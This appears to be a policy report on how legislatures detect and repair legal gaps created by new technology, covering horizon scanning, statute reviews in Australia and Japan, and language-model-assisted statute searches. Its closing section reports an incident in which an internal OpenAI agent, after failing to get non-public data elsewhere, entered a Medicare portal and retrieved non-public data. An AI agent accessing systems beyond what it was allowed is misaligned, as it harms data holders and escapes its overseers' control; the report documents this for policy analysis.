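Legislators can know that a law has a gap without knowing how to fix it. In 1824 members of Congress knew that boilers were killing people but had no idea what to require of boiler makers. The Franklin Institute's experiments could help answer that question, but a reviewer comparing statutes with technologies could not have. On wiretapping, by contrast, people knew of several remedies but wanted incompatible ones.

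Early knowledge also seems to have helped once a shock came. In 1938 Congress already had a bill to amend, and in 1852 it could draw on recommendations that were 12 years old. The British government had promised a ban on reproductive cloning before the court ruled against the government. Without such preparation, a legislature may respond to an emergency slowly or pass a weak law, as Congress did after the *Moselle*. Preparation would not have shortened the years of waiting before the shock, but its usefulness afterward suggests that someone who finds a gap should draft the repair as well as report the problem.

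### The cases that nobody remembers

The five repair lags in the table average nearly 18 years, if the crop case counts as 24. This average is a poor guide to how long legal repair usually takes. It would fall to 11 years if the 1934 Communications Act counted as the repair for wiretapping. A more serious problem is that these cases are well known partly because the law failed for so long.

This effect can be large. Suppose that two gaps open every year, and the government closes one after a year and the other after 20 years. The true average duration is 10.5 years. But a list of the gaps open on a given day would include one short gap and 20 long ones, with an average duration of about 19 years. Gaps that stay open longer also have more time to contribute to a disaster, and disasters are the reason many gaps are recorded.

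Some repairs were faster, but sources usually mention them only in passing. Ruggles credits France with the first effective code for steam vessels and says it had comparatively few accidents. New York and Louisiana also regulated steamboats long before Congress did. France and those states had no better theory of boilers than Congress had, so their example suggests that Congress could have acted sooner. California passed the first American law against eavesdropping in 1862, when the telegraph was new. This report's evidence for that date is a remark about a Supreme Court opinion, quoted in a mailing-list message by Broiles (1997), *Re: US Wiretaps Before 1968?*. Routine updates get even less attention. For example, American officials kept raising the limits on computer exports as chips improved.

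Sometimes people become safer without any new law. Langlois and colleagues dispute the usual view that unregulated steamboats were out of control. Between 1825 and 1851, explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers fell by 93%, as mechanics improved boilers and pumps and owners had more reason to train their crews. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect on that trend. But traffic grew so quickly that explosion deaths rose from 30 in 1825 to 150 in 1851. Whether the law was failing more badly by 1851 depends on whether a government should try to reduce a passenger's risk on a given trip or the total number of deaths.

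The selection of cases can also make ignorance look less important than it was. A historian who knows that boilers exploded can search the archives for the first person to warn about them, and will often find someone. Officials at the time received that warning along with many others that came to nothing. Gaps that nobody has noticed have the longest detection lags, but they cannot appear in any table. So although these cases are good evidence that knowing about a gap is often not enough to get it closed, they are poor evidence of how many gaps are still unknown.

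A fairer test would list suspected gaps before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow every one. The crop case includes something close to such a list. In 2015 the inspector general reviewed the 28 recommendations made to APHIS ten years earlier and found that the agency had failed to carry out the agreed action on three. Many of the 28 probably concerned administration more than law. But one of the three was the advice to use the weed powers, and the rule APHIS adopted in 2020 still did not follow that advice.

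## Can horizon scanning find a gap before harm does?

A one-off review by the National Academies gave APHIS early warning about its rule on engineered crops. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy. Governments that do it regularly hope to get such warnings routinely.

### How a scan works

*Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) divides horizon scanning in health care into five steps: identifying signals, filtering out the irrelevant ones, ranking the rest, assessing the most important and passing on the results. In England, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University does this for new medicines. Its staff search registers of clinical trials, read press releases and ask drug companies about their plans. They keep a database of medicines that may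 reach the market within about five years. For each suitable medicine, they write a briefing for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) up to 24 months before the medicine's expected approval. If NICE recommends a medicine, the health service normally has three months to fund it.

Many fields have no register of upcoming developments, so scanners rely on experts. The conservation scientist Bill Sutherland started an annual scan after the United States and the European Union began promoting biofuels in 2006. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, but Sutherland and Ockendon think conservationists could have foreseen it if they had been looking (*Conservation issues on the horizon*, 2019). The scan has run since 2009 on a budget of £9,000 a year. In the latest round, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues started with 96 issues, discussed 35 at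 a workshop and chose 15 (*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 2026).

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) used a similar procedure in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. They asked 38 participants for issues that were new, plausible and likely to have a large impact, and received 83. The participants anonymously scored each issue out of 1,000 and said whether they had heard of it before. They then discussed the top 41 at a workshop and scored them again to produce a final list of 20.

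The wording of an issue can affect its score. Wintle and colleagues warned in an earlier scan of the same field, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" usually outscores a specific one because it contains many smaller issues. But a broad issue gives officials little to act on. Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues work best, such as the spread of invasive lionfish in the Atlantic.

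### Matching a signal to a law

These scans end with a list of developments. Kemp and colleagues, for example, listed "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask what an experiment is for, and suggested that new biosecurity guidelines might be necessary. A legislator would also want to know which existing safety rules assume that whoever runs an experiment knows its purpose. To find gaps in the law, someone has to take each development and look for laws with unstated assumptions that it could make false.

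The scanners could keep the results in a register, with one entry for each assumption. The table shows what they might have written about cloning, home-made guns and chatbots.

| Signal | Legal provision | Fact the provision relies on | Evidence that the fact no longer holds | Who could change the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell nuclear replacement | Definition of "embryo" in section 1(1) of the UK's 1990 Act | Every embryo begins with fertilisation | A live birth from an egg that no sperm fertilised | Parliament |
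| 3D-printed guns | Exception for personal gun-making in the US Gun Control Act | Making a working gun takes money and skill | A novice can print one cheaply | Congress |
| Chatbots that write their own answers | Definitions of regulated services in the UK's Online Safety Act | Harmful material comes from other users, searches or pornography sites | Many children use a chatbot that fits none of the definitions | Parliament |

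Officials would have had to check the entry on guns repeatedly, because making them at home became easier only gradually. A legislation stress test works in the opposite direction, from a harm to the law.

Someone also has to act on the entry. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* observes that conservation organisations often ignore scans because the results have little to do with their priorities. It suggests that each organisation state in advance what would make it act. A justice department could likewise commit to reviewing the exception for home-made guns once a printed gun costs less than one from a shop. Officials would then find it harder to argue, after the price had fallen, that it was still too early for a review.

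### Two British scanning bodies

The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), set up its horizon scanning function in 2004, the year after the House of Lords settled the cloning case. HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)* (2026), a set of papers for the committee that ranks the topics each year, describes the procedure. A topic gets high priority if it is within the regulator's remit and meets at least two of four other criteria: clinics are likely to use the technique within three years, demand would be high, it is feasible, and it raises ethical issues or public interest.

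Under these criteria, stem-cell embryo models would have only medium priority, because they are outside the regulator's remit and clinics are not about to use them. But the regulator gives them high priority because they are relevant to its work on law reform. Another high-priority topic is scientific findings relevant to the 14-day limit on growing embryos, so part of this scan is already tied to a specific legal rule.

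Artificial wombs are only on a "watching brief", so staff do not search the literature on them systematically. This is reasonable for preparing clinics for new treatments but less so for checking the law, because a lawyer can reread a definition long before the technology works, as Bennett Moses did with Victoria's fertility law.

The committee is still active, and its minutes list topics for its annual meeting with international experts, including ways to improve egg quality (HFEA, 2026). The regulator uses the scan to prepare policy positions and guidance, but only Parliament can amend the Act, and the committee does not attribute any amendment to the scan in its papers. The UK did not need a scan to identify mitochondrial donation before allowing it in 2015, because Parliament had already provided for it in 2008.

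The Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent expert committee, covers the whole economy. In December 2020 it collected 542 innovations that were likely to reach the market within ten years, according to its *About us* page. It then prioritised them. The Council's job is to recommend reforms that help beneficial innovations come into use quickly and safely, so it has most reason to look for laws that obstruct innovators. A safety law that has stopped protecting people may not obstruct any innovator, so the Council could easily miss it.

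The Council's study of nuclear fusion did precede a change in the law. Unlike conventional nuclear power, fusion cannot cause a meltdown, and the government had to decide whether fusion plants needed the same licensing. In June 2021 the Council recommended leaving fusion plants to the workplace safety and environmental regulators. BEIS, the business department, replied that it could not yet take a firm view. A year later the science minister accepted the recommendation in a letter (Freeman, 2022, *Regulatory Horizons Council Report on Fusion Energy Regulation*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government would amend the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 to exclude fusion plants, and the Energy Act 2023 did so.

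It is hard to say how much credit the Council deserves. Freeman called its report "enormously helpful" but wrote that the government had been working on the question for three years. For *Tranche 1* (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2022), the Council interviewed 14 people involved in its first four studies, mostly officials and regulators. They praised the reports for bringing evidence together, though some said the reports did not always contain new information. They also thought it was too soon to judge the reports' effect on regulation. On fusion, the Council helped to settle a question that officials already knew about. Help of that kind can shorten the repair lag but not the detection lag.

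The Regulatory Horizons Council became part of the government's Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2025. Its charter (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2026) commits the government to publicly accepting or rejecting each recommendation within three months, and to giving reasons when it disagrees. This makes the Council's reports harder to ignore. But the government sets the Council's work programme each year, though the Council can identify further topics itself. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which served the legislature instead, has published nothing since it lost its funding in 1995.

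### How often scans are right

Few scanning bodies have published checks on their old predictions. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific papers and the news to trace what had happened to the 15 topics on the 2009 conservation list. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues credit the conservation scans with identifying microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before they drew public attention.

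Eleven topics out of 15 is a good result, but several of the reviewers had helped to run the scans. They also checked only the topics on the list, so the result does not show how many important developments the panel missed. Comparing the listed topics with those the panel rejected would help to show whether its scoring was useful. If most of the rejected topics had also become important, a random selection would have done about as well.

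The review also found little evidence of a link between participants' expertise and the topics they chose. This is mildly reassuring, since Sutherland and Ockendon had struggled to recruit people who understood a wide range of new technologies. But a panel can still miss a technology because none of its members has heard of it. The effect on conservation organisations was mixed. Sutherland and colleagues reported that the proportion working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for the other six.

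*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) did count what Britain's national early-warning system for health technologies had missed. Three to five years after the system made its predictions, experts judged which technologies had made an impact. The system had flagged 71% of those that had, and had correctly passed over 73% of those that had not. But only 14% of the technologies it flagged made an impact, because so few technologies did overall.

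The 71% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. An interval that wide suggests that the study included fewer than ten technologies of this kind. Simpson and colleagues also found that 98% of the technologies the system passed over made no impact. But their figures imply that only about 6% of all the technologies made an impact, so a system that never issued a warning would have been right about 94% of them.

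Warnings are also hard to score because acting on them could prevent the harm they predict. Simpson and colleagues point out that an early-warning system may reduce a technology's impact, because the system's main purpose is to help control how the technology spreads. Similarly, if Parliament closed a gap in the law before it caused harm, a later reviewer might count the warning as a false alarm.

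More recent evaluations use measures that are easier to collect but less informative. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 emerging technologies, such as medical devices and diagnostic tests, that a Spanish national programme had identified. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% of the technologies had later received a full official assessment, and the scan had found each of them three years earlier. The programme gave useful notice, but a full assessment does not prove that a technology mattered, and the analysis did not count technologies that the scan had missed.

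Khan and colleagues followed 693 topics that the Innovation Observatory sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them. By November 2021 it had published guidance on only 70, while 137 had been dropped or put on hold, most often because the company withdrew its application or chose not to submit evidence. So NICE usually agreed with the Observatory about which topics deserved attention, but even a short-term forecast about one medicine could fail because a company changed its plans.

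These studies all measure whether a development became important or received official attention. Their percentages cannot be applied directly to legal gaps, because none of the studies measures whether the scan found a law that had lost its effect. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that there is no standard guidance on how to report a scan, which also makes scans difficult to compare.

### Why many warnings will be wrong

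The share of warnings that prove right depends heavily on how many real gaps there are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scan collects 100 signals, 10 of which point to real gaps. The scan catches six of those 10 (60%) and wrongly flags nine of the other 90 (10%). Officials receive 15 warnings, of which six are right, and hear nothing about the other four gaps.

Now suppose the scanners collect 1,000 signals but there are still only 10 real gaps. With the same error rates, they issue 105 warnings, of which six are right. The scanners judge each signal as well as before, but officials who check the warnings will find that 99 are false, and may stop reading them.

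From 2023 to 2025, European food safety experts judged 16 of the 152 issues they discussed, or about one in ten, to be emerging risks. In 2023 they identified five from 32 issues. In 2024 they identified seven from 65, according to Food Safety News' *EU networks identify seven emerging risks* (2025). Food Safety News' *Four emerging risks identified in EFSA report* (2026) reports four from 55 in 2025. These were the experts' judgements at the time, and some may prove mistaken.

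Even a real risk may not involve a gap in the law. The risks discussed for 2025 included the use of a substance that makes fish look fresh. This use is already illegal, so the remedy is probably better inspection. Someone has to check whether each warning involves a gap in the law, which is another reason to include a lawyer in the scan.

How many false alarms a government should accept depends on what it does with a warning. If a lawyer just spends an afternoon checking a definition, nine wasted afternoons are worth it to find six gaps. The same error rate would be far too high if each warning led to a new statute. A government can therefore require little evidence to check a law and much more to change it. The four missed gaps are harder to deal with, because without a warning nobody knows to look for them.

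### Scanning for AI

Health scanners get more advance notice than AI scanners. A medicine spends years in trials, many of them on public registers, and companies enter their plans in a shared database called UK PharmaScan. An AI developer can release a model with new abilities after much less public notice, and users may discover more abilities later. Scans that rely on published research will often be late. The fertility regulator gives AI high priority and meets all year round, but its committee reviewed the literature on AI in February 2024 and not again until February 2026. Its next full search across all priority topics is due in 2028. Members can raise an important study between reviews, but only if one of them notices it.

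Kemp and colleagues sorted their issues by when they were likely to matter: within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Even the shortest of these periods may cover several generations of AI models, so an official could not use these categories to decide which law to check this year. Officials would do better to check the register of legal assumptions on fixed dates and whenever a developer releases a much more capable model.

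AI is also easier for scanners to assess because anyone with access to a new model can test it immediately. A privacy regulator, for instance, could repeat the deanonymisation experiment by Lermen and colleagues on every major model and record the results beside the legal exemption they relate to. The regulator would not need to forecast the technology's effects on society, which is the difficulty in the Collingridge dilemma. But it could test only those assumptions that somebody had already written down.

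An early warning also has to reach someone with authority over the activity. The 2017 bioengineering scan included heritable gene editing in human embryos. A researcher in China, He Jiankui, later announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. The scan had identified the issue in time, but its 27 participants came from Britain and the United States and had no power over his laboratory. A government that scans for AI risks has the same problem when the developer is overseas.

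Little of the government scanning done in 2025 and 2026 is tied to named laws. The fertility regulator's work on the 14-day rule is an exception. By contrast, the UK environment department's scanning project, described in the UK Government's *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), produced "megatrends" too broad to match with a section of a statute. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and reports that scanners struggle to interpret early signals. It is unclear whether any government has published an AI scan that pairs each new capability with the legal provision it threatens.

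The way the UK government is organised would make such a scan difficult. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, a comparison of foresight in four countries, describes British scanning as fragmented between departments. One AI model can affect laws on privacy, fraud and weapons, which belong to different departments. The officials who follow AI research may not be the ones who know what those laws assume.

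## What have reviews of existing statutes found?

Because a statute review starts with the law, a government should find its results easier to act on than those of a horizon scan, which starts with a technology and may never get to a specific statute. Australia and Japan have both completed large statute reviews since 2022. Australian officials asked whether laws that protect patients and consumers still work when a product contains AI. Japanese officials looked for laws that made people use paper or turn up in person for tasks that could be done on a computer.

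### What Australia's medicines regulator found

In its 2024–25 budget, the Australian government set aside A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy, including immediate reviews of health, consumer and copyright law. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, reviewed its Act and all regulations under it. It asked people who make, use or prescribe devices whether particular definitions, offences and exemptions still worked. Its workshops had 305 participants, and the TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) records 53 formal responses and more than 2,300 individual comments.

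In *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the TGA called its framework "largely appropriate" and made 14 findings. In eight of them it called for another review, though one of these findings is about its website. The regulator was therefore less sure about several rules than its overall verdict suggests.

One doubt is about the word "supply". The Act places duties on the company that supplies a device in Australia, which works well for physical devices. But patients can now use medical software that runs on an overseas server, and people told the TGA they were confused about how the Act applied. Another doubt is about offences that only a "person" can commit. If an AI system does something the Act prohibits without the knowledge of whoever deployed it, the wording may not identify who is responsible.

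In Australia, software that predicts how a patient's illness will develop counts as low risk, so no independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale. *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), found that 61% of respondents thought the classification rules largely appropriate for AI, while 76% wanted a future review of the rules for some software devices. Some respondents said predictions of how an illness will develop increasingly determine whether a patient gets treatment. The TGA put off deciding whether to change the rules for this software until it had more information and other countries were considering the same change. It has a practical reason to keep its rules consistent with theirs, because most devices above the lowest risk class enter Australia on the basis of overseas certificates.

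The TGA was firmer about one of its own exclusions. In 2021 it excluded 15 types of software from its rules, either because they were not medical devices or because another body already oversaw the risk. By 2025 it had concluded that the exclusion for digital mental health tools was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review. This implies that it detected the problem within four years, sooner than in the steamboat and wiretapping cases. The TGA had kept checking the exclusions as products became more complex and began to use AI. It had only 15 to check, and it had recorded its reason for each.

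The review also found a possible breach of the law involving AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. Developers told the TGA that their scribes only summarised what was said, which would mean they were not medical devices. But users reported that scribes frequently suggested diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned, and a product that does this needs approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* reports that after 12 months of talks with companies, the TGA was moving to take compliance action against those whose scribes worked as unapproved devices.

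### Health records and consumer goods

Australia's health department reviewed six other Acts, which cover Medicare, subsidised medicines, health records, private insurance and aged care. Its officials read the Acts in detail and looked for recurring weaknesses. The department's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) concluded that the Acts could largely accommodate AI with minor and technical amendments.

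One weakness was in the secrecy offences. Some apply only if a person discloses information, or if someone discloses it to a person. The department warned that people could use AI models to get around these offences. Its officials could find this gap just by reading the Acts.

The department also found that some health products, such as AI scribes and certain wearable devices, fell outside the TGA's rules. It suggested that the proposed guardrails for high-risk AI could cover these products, but the government later moved away from the guardrails. The TGA's report, published four months after the department's, suggested that many scribes might come under its rules after all, because of what users said the products did.

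The third review covered the Australian Consumer Law, which applies to almost everything a consumer buys and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from unsafe goods. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law's general principles well adapted to AI, but identified three places where Parliament might need to change the wording.

Two of the law's definitions can be hard to apply to AI and software. The liability rules for unsafe products cover goods but not services, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI product is a good or a service. The law also defines a manufacturer as someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", which fits a farmer or a car maker better than a software company.

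The third is a defence that lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that a defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This is fair if the manufacturer loses control of the product at that point, but the maker of a smart fridge can send it a faulty software update two years after the sale. Because the fridge was safe when the customer bought it, the defence could protect the manufacturer even though its update made the fridge dangerous. Treasury suggested that the defence might depend instead on when the manufacturer gives up control.

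Among the Australian reviewers' findings, this is the clearest case of a safety rule that relies on an unstated fact. Treasury cites figures showing that 47% of Australian adults had a smart device in 2018 and 83% in 2022. Unless an earlier official report raised the problem, it took at least about seven years to detect.

Treasury rejected several other changes because it had found no evidence that they were necessary. These included a mandatory safety standard for AI goods and a rule, then under discussion in the European Union, that would sometimes presume a company's fault had caused an AI system's failure. Treasury responded similarly to concerns about psychological harm. Some respondents worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, and pointed out that the statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury replied that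 the existing rules might support a claim in an appropriate case, although no court had yet applied them to psychological harm.

Treasury also declared some questions out of scope, including whether safety standards should extend to more kinds of services and whether buyers of complex software have too much to prove. These limits matter for AI because companies often provide it as a service and an injured customer may have no way to find out how it works. According to Treasury's web page *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, Australian governments "will now consider the review's findings".

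### The Law Commission's broader approach

Each Australian reviewer worked on a particular group of statutes. The Law Commission of England and Wales, a standing law reform body of the kind Bennett Moses favours, took a broader approach in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*. It started with features of AI, such as autonomy and opacity, and asked how they would affect legal ideas that many statutes share, including causation and the mental element of a crime. It warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system does harm and no person is legally responsible. It also raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have, but did not recommend it.

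The paper is useful mainly as a list of questions to ask about each law, since it neither proposed reforms nor counted gaps across the statute book. For example, the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Treasury notes that the UK, unlike the EU, gives claimants no special right to information and no presumption that helps them prove a defect. Someone injured by a product containing several companies' software could therefore have a strong claim in principle but be unable to prove it.

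### Japan's search for outdated methods

Japan's search was far larger than the Australian reviews and is the largest known of its kind. The government set up a commission on digital reform in November 2021. By the first meeting of the commission's working group in February 2022, officials had checked about 10,000 laws and found about 5,000 provisions that required an "analog" method, according to the Digital Agency's *Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee Working Group (First)*. They then widened the search to about 40,000 laws and other instruments, according to Kono (2023), *アナログ規制の一掃に向けた取組の進捗とデジタル臨調の今後の検討課題*, slides by the digital minister of the time. Kono explained that the pandemic had exposed how far behind Japan was in going digital, and that the aim was to remove rules that stood in the way.

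Officials sorted most of the provisions into seven categories of analog rule, plus an eighth for rules that specified floppy disks or similar media. The table gives the results from the Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025), a progress report whose totals also include official notices and circulars.

| Category | What the rule requires | Provisions found | Needed change | Changed by 30 September 2025 |
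|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Someone checks a thing by eye | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | An inspector examines a business at its premises | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | Someone inspects a thing at fixed intervals | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Permanent or full-time presence | A qualified person stays at a site or works only there | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| In-person courses | People attend training in a room | 627 | 597 | 585 |
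| Written notice | Someone displays a paper notice at a set place | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| On-site viewing | People visit an office to see records | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and similar media | People submit or store data on a named medium | 2,095 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other requests from business | Various | 43 | 43 | 39 |
| Total | | 12,205 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

Within about three years of settling its timetable in December 2022, the government had dealt with 98% of the provisions that needed change. That was much faster than most of the historical repairs, but the task was easier. Ministers could change most of the seven kinds of rule through orders and ordinances, without amending an Act, according to an official outline on Japanese Law Translation. Sometimes a notice explaining the existing wording was enough. For example, the environment ministry issued one listing eight technologies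 that operators could use to inspect retaining walls and similar structures at waste sites. The Digital Agency stopped updating its public tally on 28 September 2026, according to its *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*.

The agency also checks every new government bill before it goes to parliament. In the ordinary session of 2025, it found 140 provisions, in 27 of the 59 bills, that might require an analog method. It confirmed that people could comply with 136 of them digitally. The other four allowed officials to inspect premises in person. The Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (9th meeting)* (2025) explains that the agency kept these because a business under suspicion might evade a remote inspection or destroy evidence. The reviewers could therefore recognise when an analog requirement was also a protection, but they were not looking for protections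 that had failed.

### Could the search be turned round?

Japan's method works because an outdated requirement usually appears in the text of the law. If a law requires someone to look at a pipe, a search for words about looking will find it. But the text may not show that a protection has failed. The American exception for home-made guns assumes that guns are hard to make but does not mention this, so no keyword would have led a reviewer to that assumption.

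Some assumptions are visible in a law's wording, however. A government could search for offences that only a "person" can commit, exemptions covering "de-identified" data, and definitions that describe one way of making something. The first search would find Australia's secrecy offences, and the last would have found the UK's 1990 definition of an embryo. Officials would have many results to sort through, because the word "person" appears throughout any country's laws. Exemptions, such as the TGA's 15 exclusions, are probably the best place to start, because each one records a decision that some activity did not need a rule.

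Another part of the Japanese exercise would be even more useful in reverse. For 1,043 provisions, many of them safety rules, ministries wanted proof that a digital method was at least as accurate as a human before they would allow it. According to the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory* (2025), the agency organised tests for 457 of the provisions and left the other 586 to the ministries, which later decided that more than a third of theirs needed no test. For instance, where the only question was whether a video call would do, they allowed it without a test. Some technologies failed their tests, and the agency marked them as unsuitable.

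One of the tests concerned water pipes. Japanese building law requires regular visual inspections of the pipes in certain buildings. The city of Machida tested whether X-rays and endoscopes could replace these inspections in a civic centre, a nursery school and a gymnasium. The new methods showed rust and scale inside the pipes, which an inspector cannot see from the outside.

A government could run similar tests on the facts its safety laws rely on, such as the anonymity of a set of records. Japan's new rules would be worth testing too. When a ministry lets people take a safety course by video, the rule starts to rely on the person on screen being the one who enrolled. AI-generated video could make that less certain.

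### Searching statutes with a language model

Japanese officials did the national search largely by hand. Local governments have the same task with fewer staff. Each has hundreds or thousands of ordinances and rules to review, and by March 2025 only 10 of the 1,788 local governments had finished. The Digital Agency built a spreadsheet tool that searches a local government's rules for set keywords and lists the matches. It reduces work that took weeks or months to about a day.

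Someone still has to judge each match, and the agency is studying whether general-purpose language models can help. Under its draft prompt, the model identifies whom a rule binds and what it requires, decides whether the rule belongs in one of the eight categories, and traces it to any national law behind it. The model then recommends an outcome, such as amending the text, issuing a notice or keeping the rule, and gives its reasons. It marks any rule it cannot classify for a human to check. In July 2025 seven local governments tried the approach on their own rules at a workshop supported by Microsoft. An official told the Digital Agency committee that the model's judgements were fairly accurate, but gave no error rate.

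A search can flag rules that need no change or miss rules that do. Japan's national figures give a rough idea of how often people searching make the first error. A third of the 12,205 provisions turned out to need no change. The share ranged from about 5% for provisions on in-person courses to about half for those on floppy disks. Not all of these were mistakes, since the Digital Agency's *Data Definition* counts rules that had already been abolished as needing no change.

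The figures do not show how many provisions the search missed. It may have missed some, because the agency's total includes provisions that ministries pointed out. To measure the misses, lawyers would have to read a random sample of laws in full and check how many of the relevant provisions the search had flagged. Searches that use a language model need the same check, because a list of matches does not show what the model missed.

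Reviewers could also give a language model each provision and have it try to list what must be true for the rule to protect anyone, which a keyword search cannot do. For the American gun law, the list might include the assumption that most people cannot make a gun at home. It would also include a great many assumptions that nobody needs to worry about, so reviewers would have the same trouble with false alarms as horizon scanners. They would then have to look beyond the statute to find out whether each important assumption was still true.

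### What a reader of statutes can miss

Reading a statute is not enough to find out whether technology has made it ineffective. Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends partly on its intended purpose, which the developers described as taking notes. A lawyer who read only the statute and that description would probably have concluded that scribes were not medical devices. The TGA learned otherwise from people who used scribes at work. Similarly, hospitals have come to depend on predictive software, but the wording of the rule that treats it as low risk has not changed, so reading the rule would not reveal that dependence.

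The Australian reviewers were also limited to their own responsibilities. The TGA left out privacy, cyber security and clinical practice, and the health department left out medical devices. Respondents told the department that even the best methods of removing names from patient records might no longer protect patients, because so many other data sources were available. A review should catch this kind of failed assumption, but the Privacy Act was not one of the six Acts under review, so the department could only point to privacy reforms under way elsewhere in government.

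A regulator that reviews its own law may also be too easily satisfied with it. The evidence from Australia is mixed. The TGA criticised an exclusion it had written four years earlier, so it was willing to admit that a rule had stopped working. Yet its last finding recommends that the framework be responsive to specific risks and to developments in comparable countries, "rather than proactive". This makes sense for a small market that imports most of its devices. But if larger countries also wait for evidence of harm, patients may be harmed before regulators find out that a rule no longer protects them.

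## Which methods saw the gap before an AI agent entered an Australian government portal?

An incident in Australia tested these methods. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. By then, officials had completed three reviews of statutes, a charity had published a legislation stress test, and the government had asked regulators to report gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute.

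### A plan that relied on existing law

The Australian Government published its National AI Plan in December 2025, after moving away from mandatory guardrails. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, left each regulator responsible for finding and dealing with harm from AI in its own field. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) would test AI systems, follow emerging risks and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators would "report any gaps in laws to the AISI".

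This arrangement combined the Productivity Commission's approach, in which regulators review the laws they know, with a modest version of the permanent monitoring that Brownsword and Bennett Moses want. But the government did not explain in the chapter what counted as a gap, how soon a regulator had to report one, or how the institute had to respond to the reports. A risk outside every regulator's field would go unreported, and the institute might take the lack of reports as a sign that the law was working.

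In April 2026, the Australian Government's reply to a Senate inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), still listed "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" among its ways of keeping people safe. The government changed direction in July, unaware that the agent had already entered the portal. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reported that it had announced an Office of AI and a set of national standards. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke that month of a more interventionist approach because of concerns about national security and the speed of the technology.

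### Who knew, and when

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turns them into a timeline. The agent was an internal OpenAI model that ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, it turned to the portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

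| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agent entered |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident | 92 |
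| 24 September | By this date, the public knows, and the government has ordered a review | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, because it found out only when it looked back over "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. The news took nine more days to reach the AI Safety Institute, although the government had created the institute to gather this kind of information. Services Australia appears not to have noticed the intrusion on its own, since the timeline shows its security team starting work only after finding the email.

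### The rapid review and the November plan

The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported the review on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the review's *Terms of Reference* the same day. The reviewers had to determine whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident, including whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms are sufficient and effective". The Productivity Commission had wanted agencies to do this gap analysis in advance, but it began three months after the agent entered the portal.

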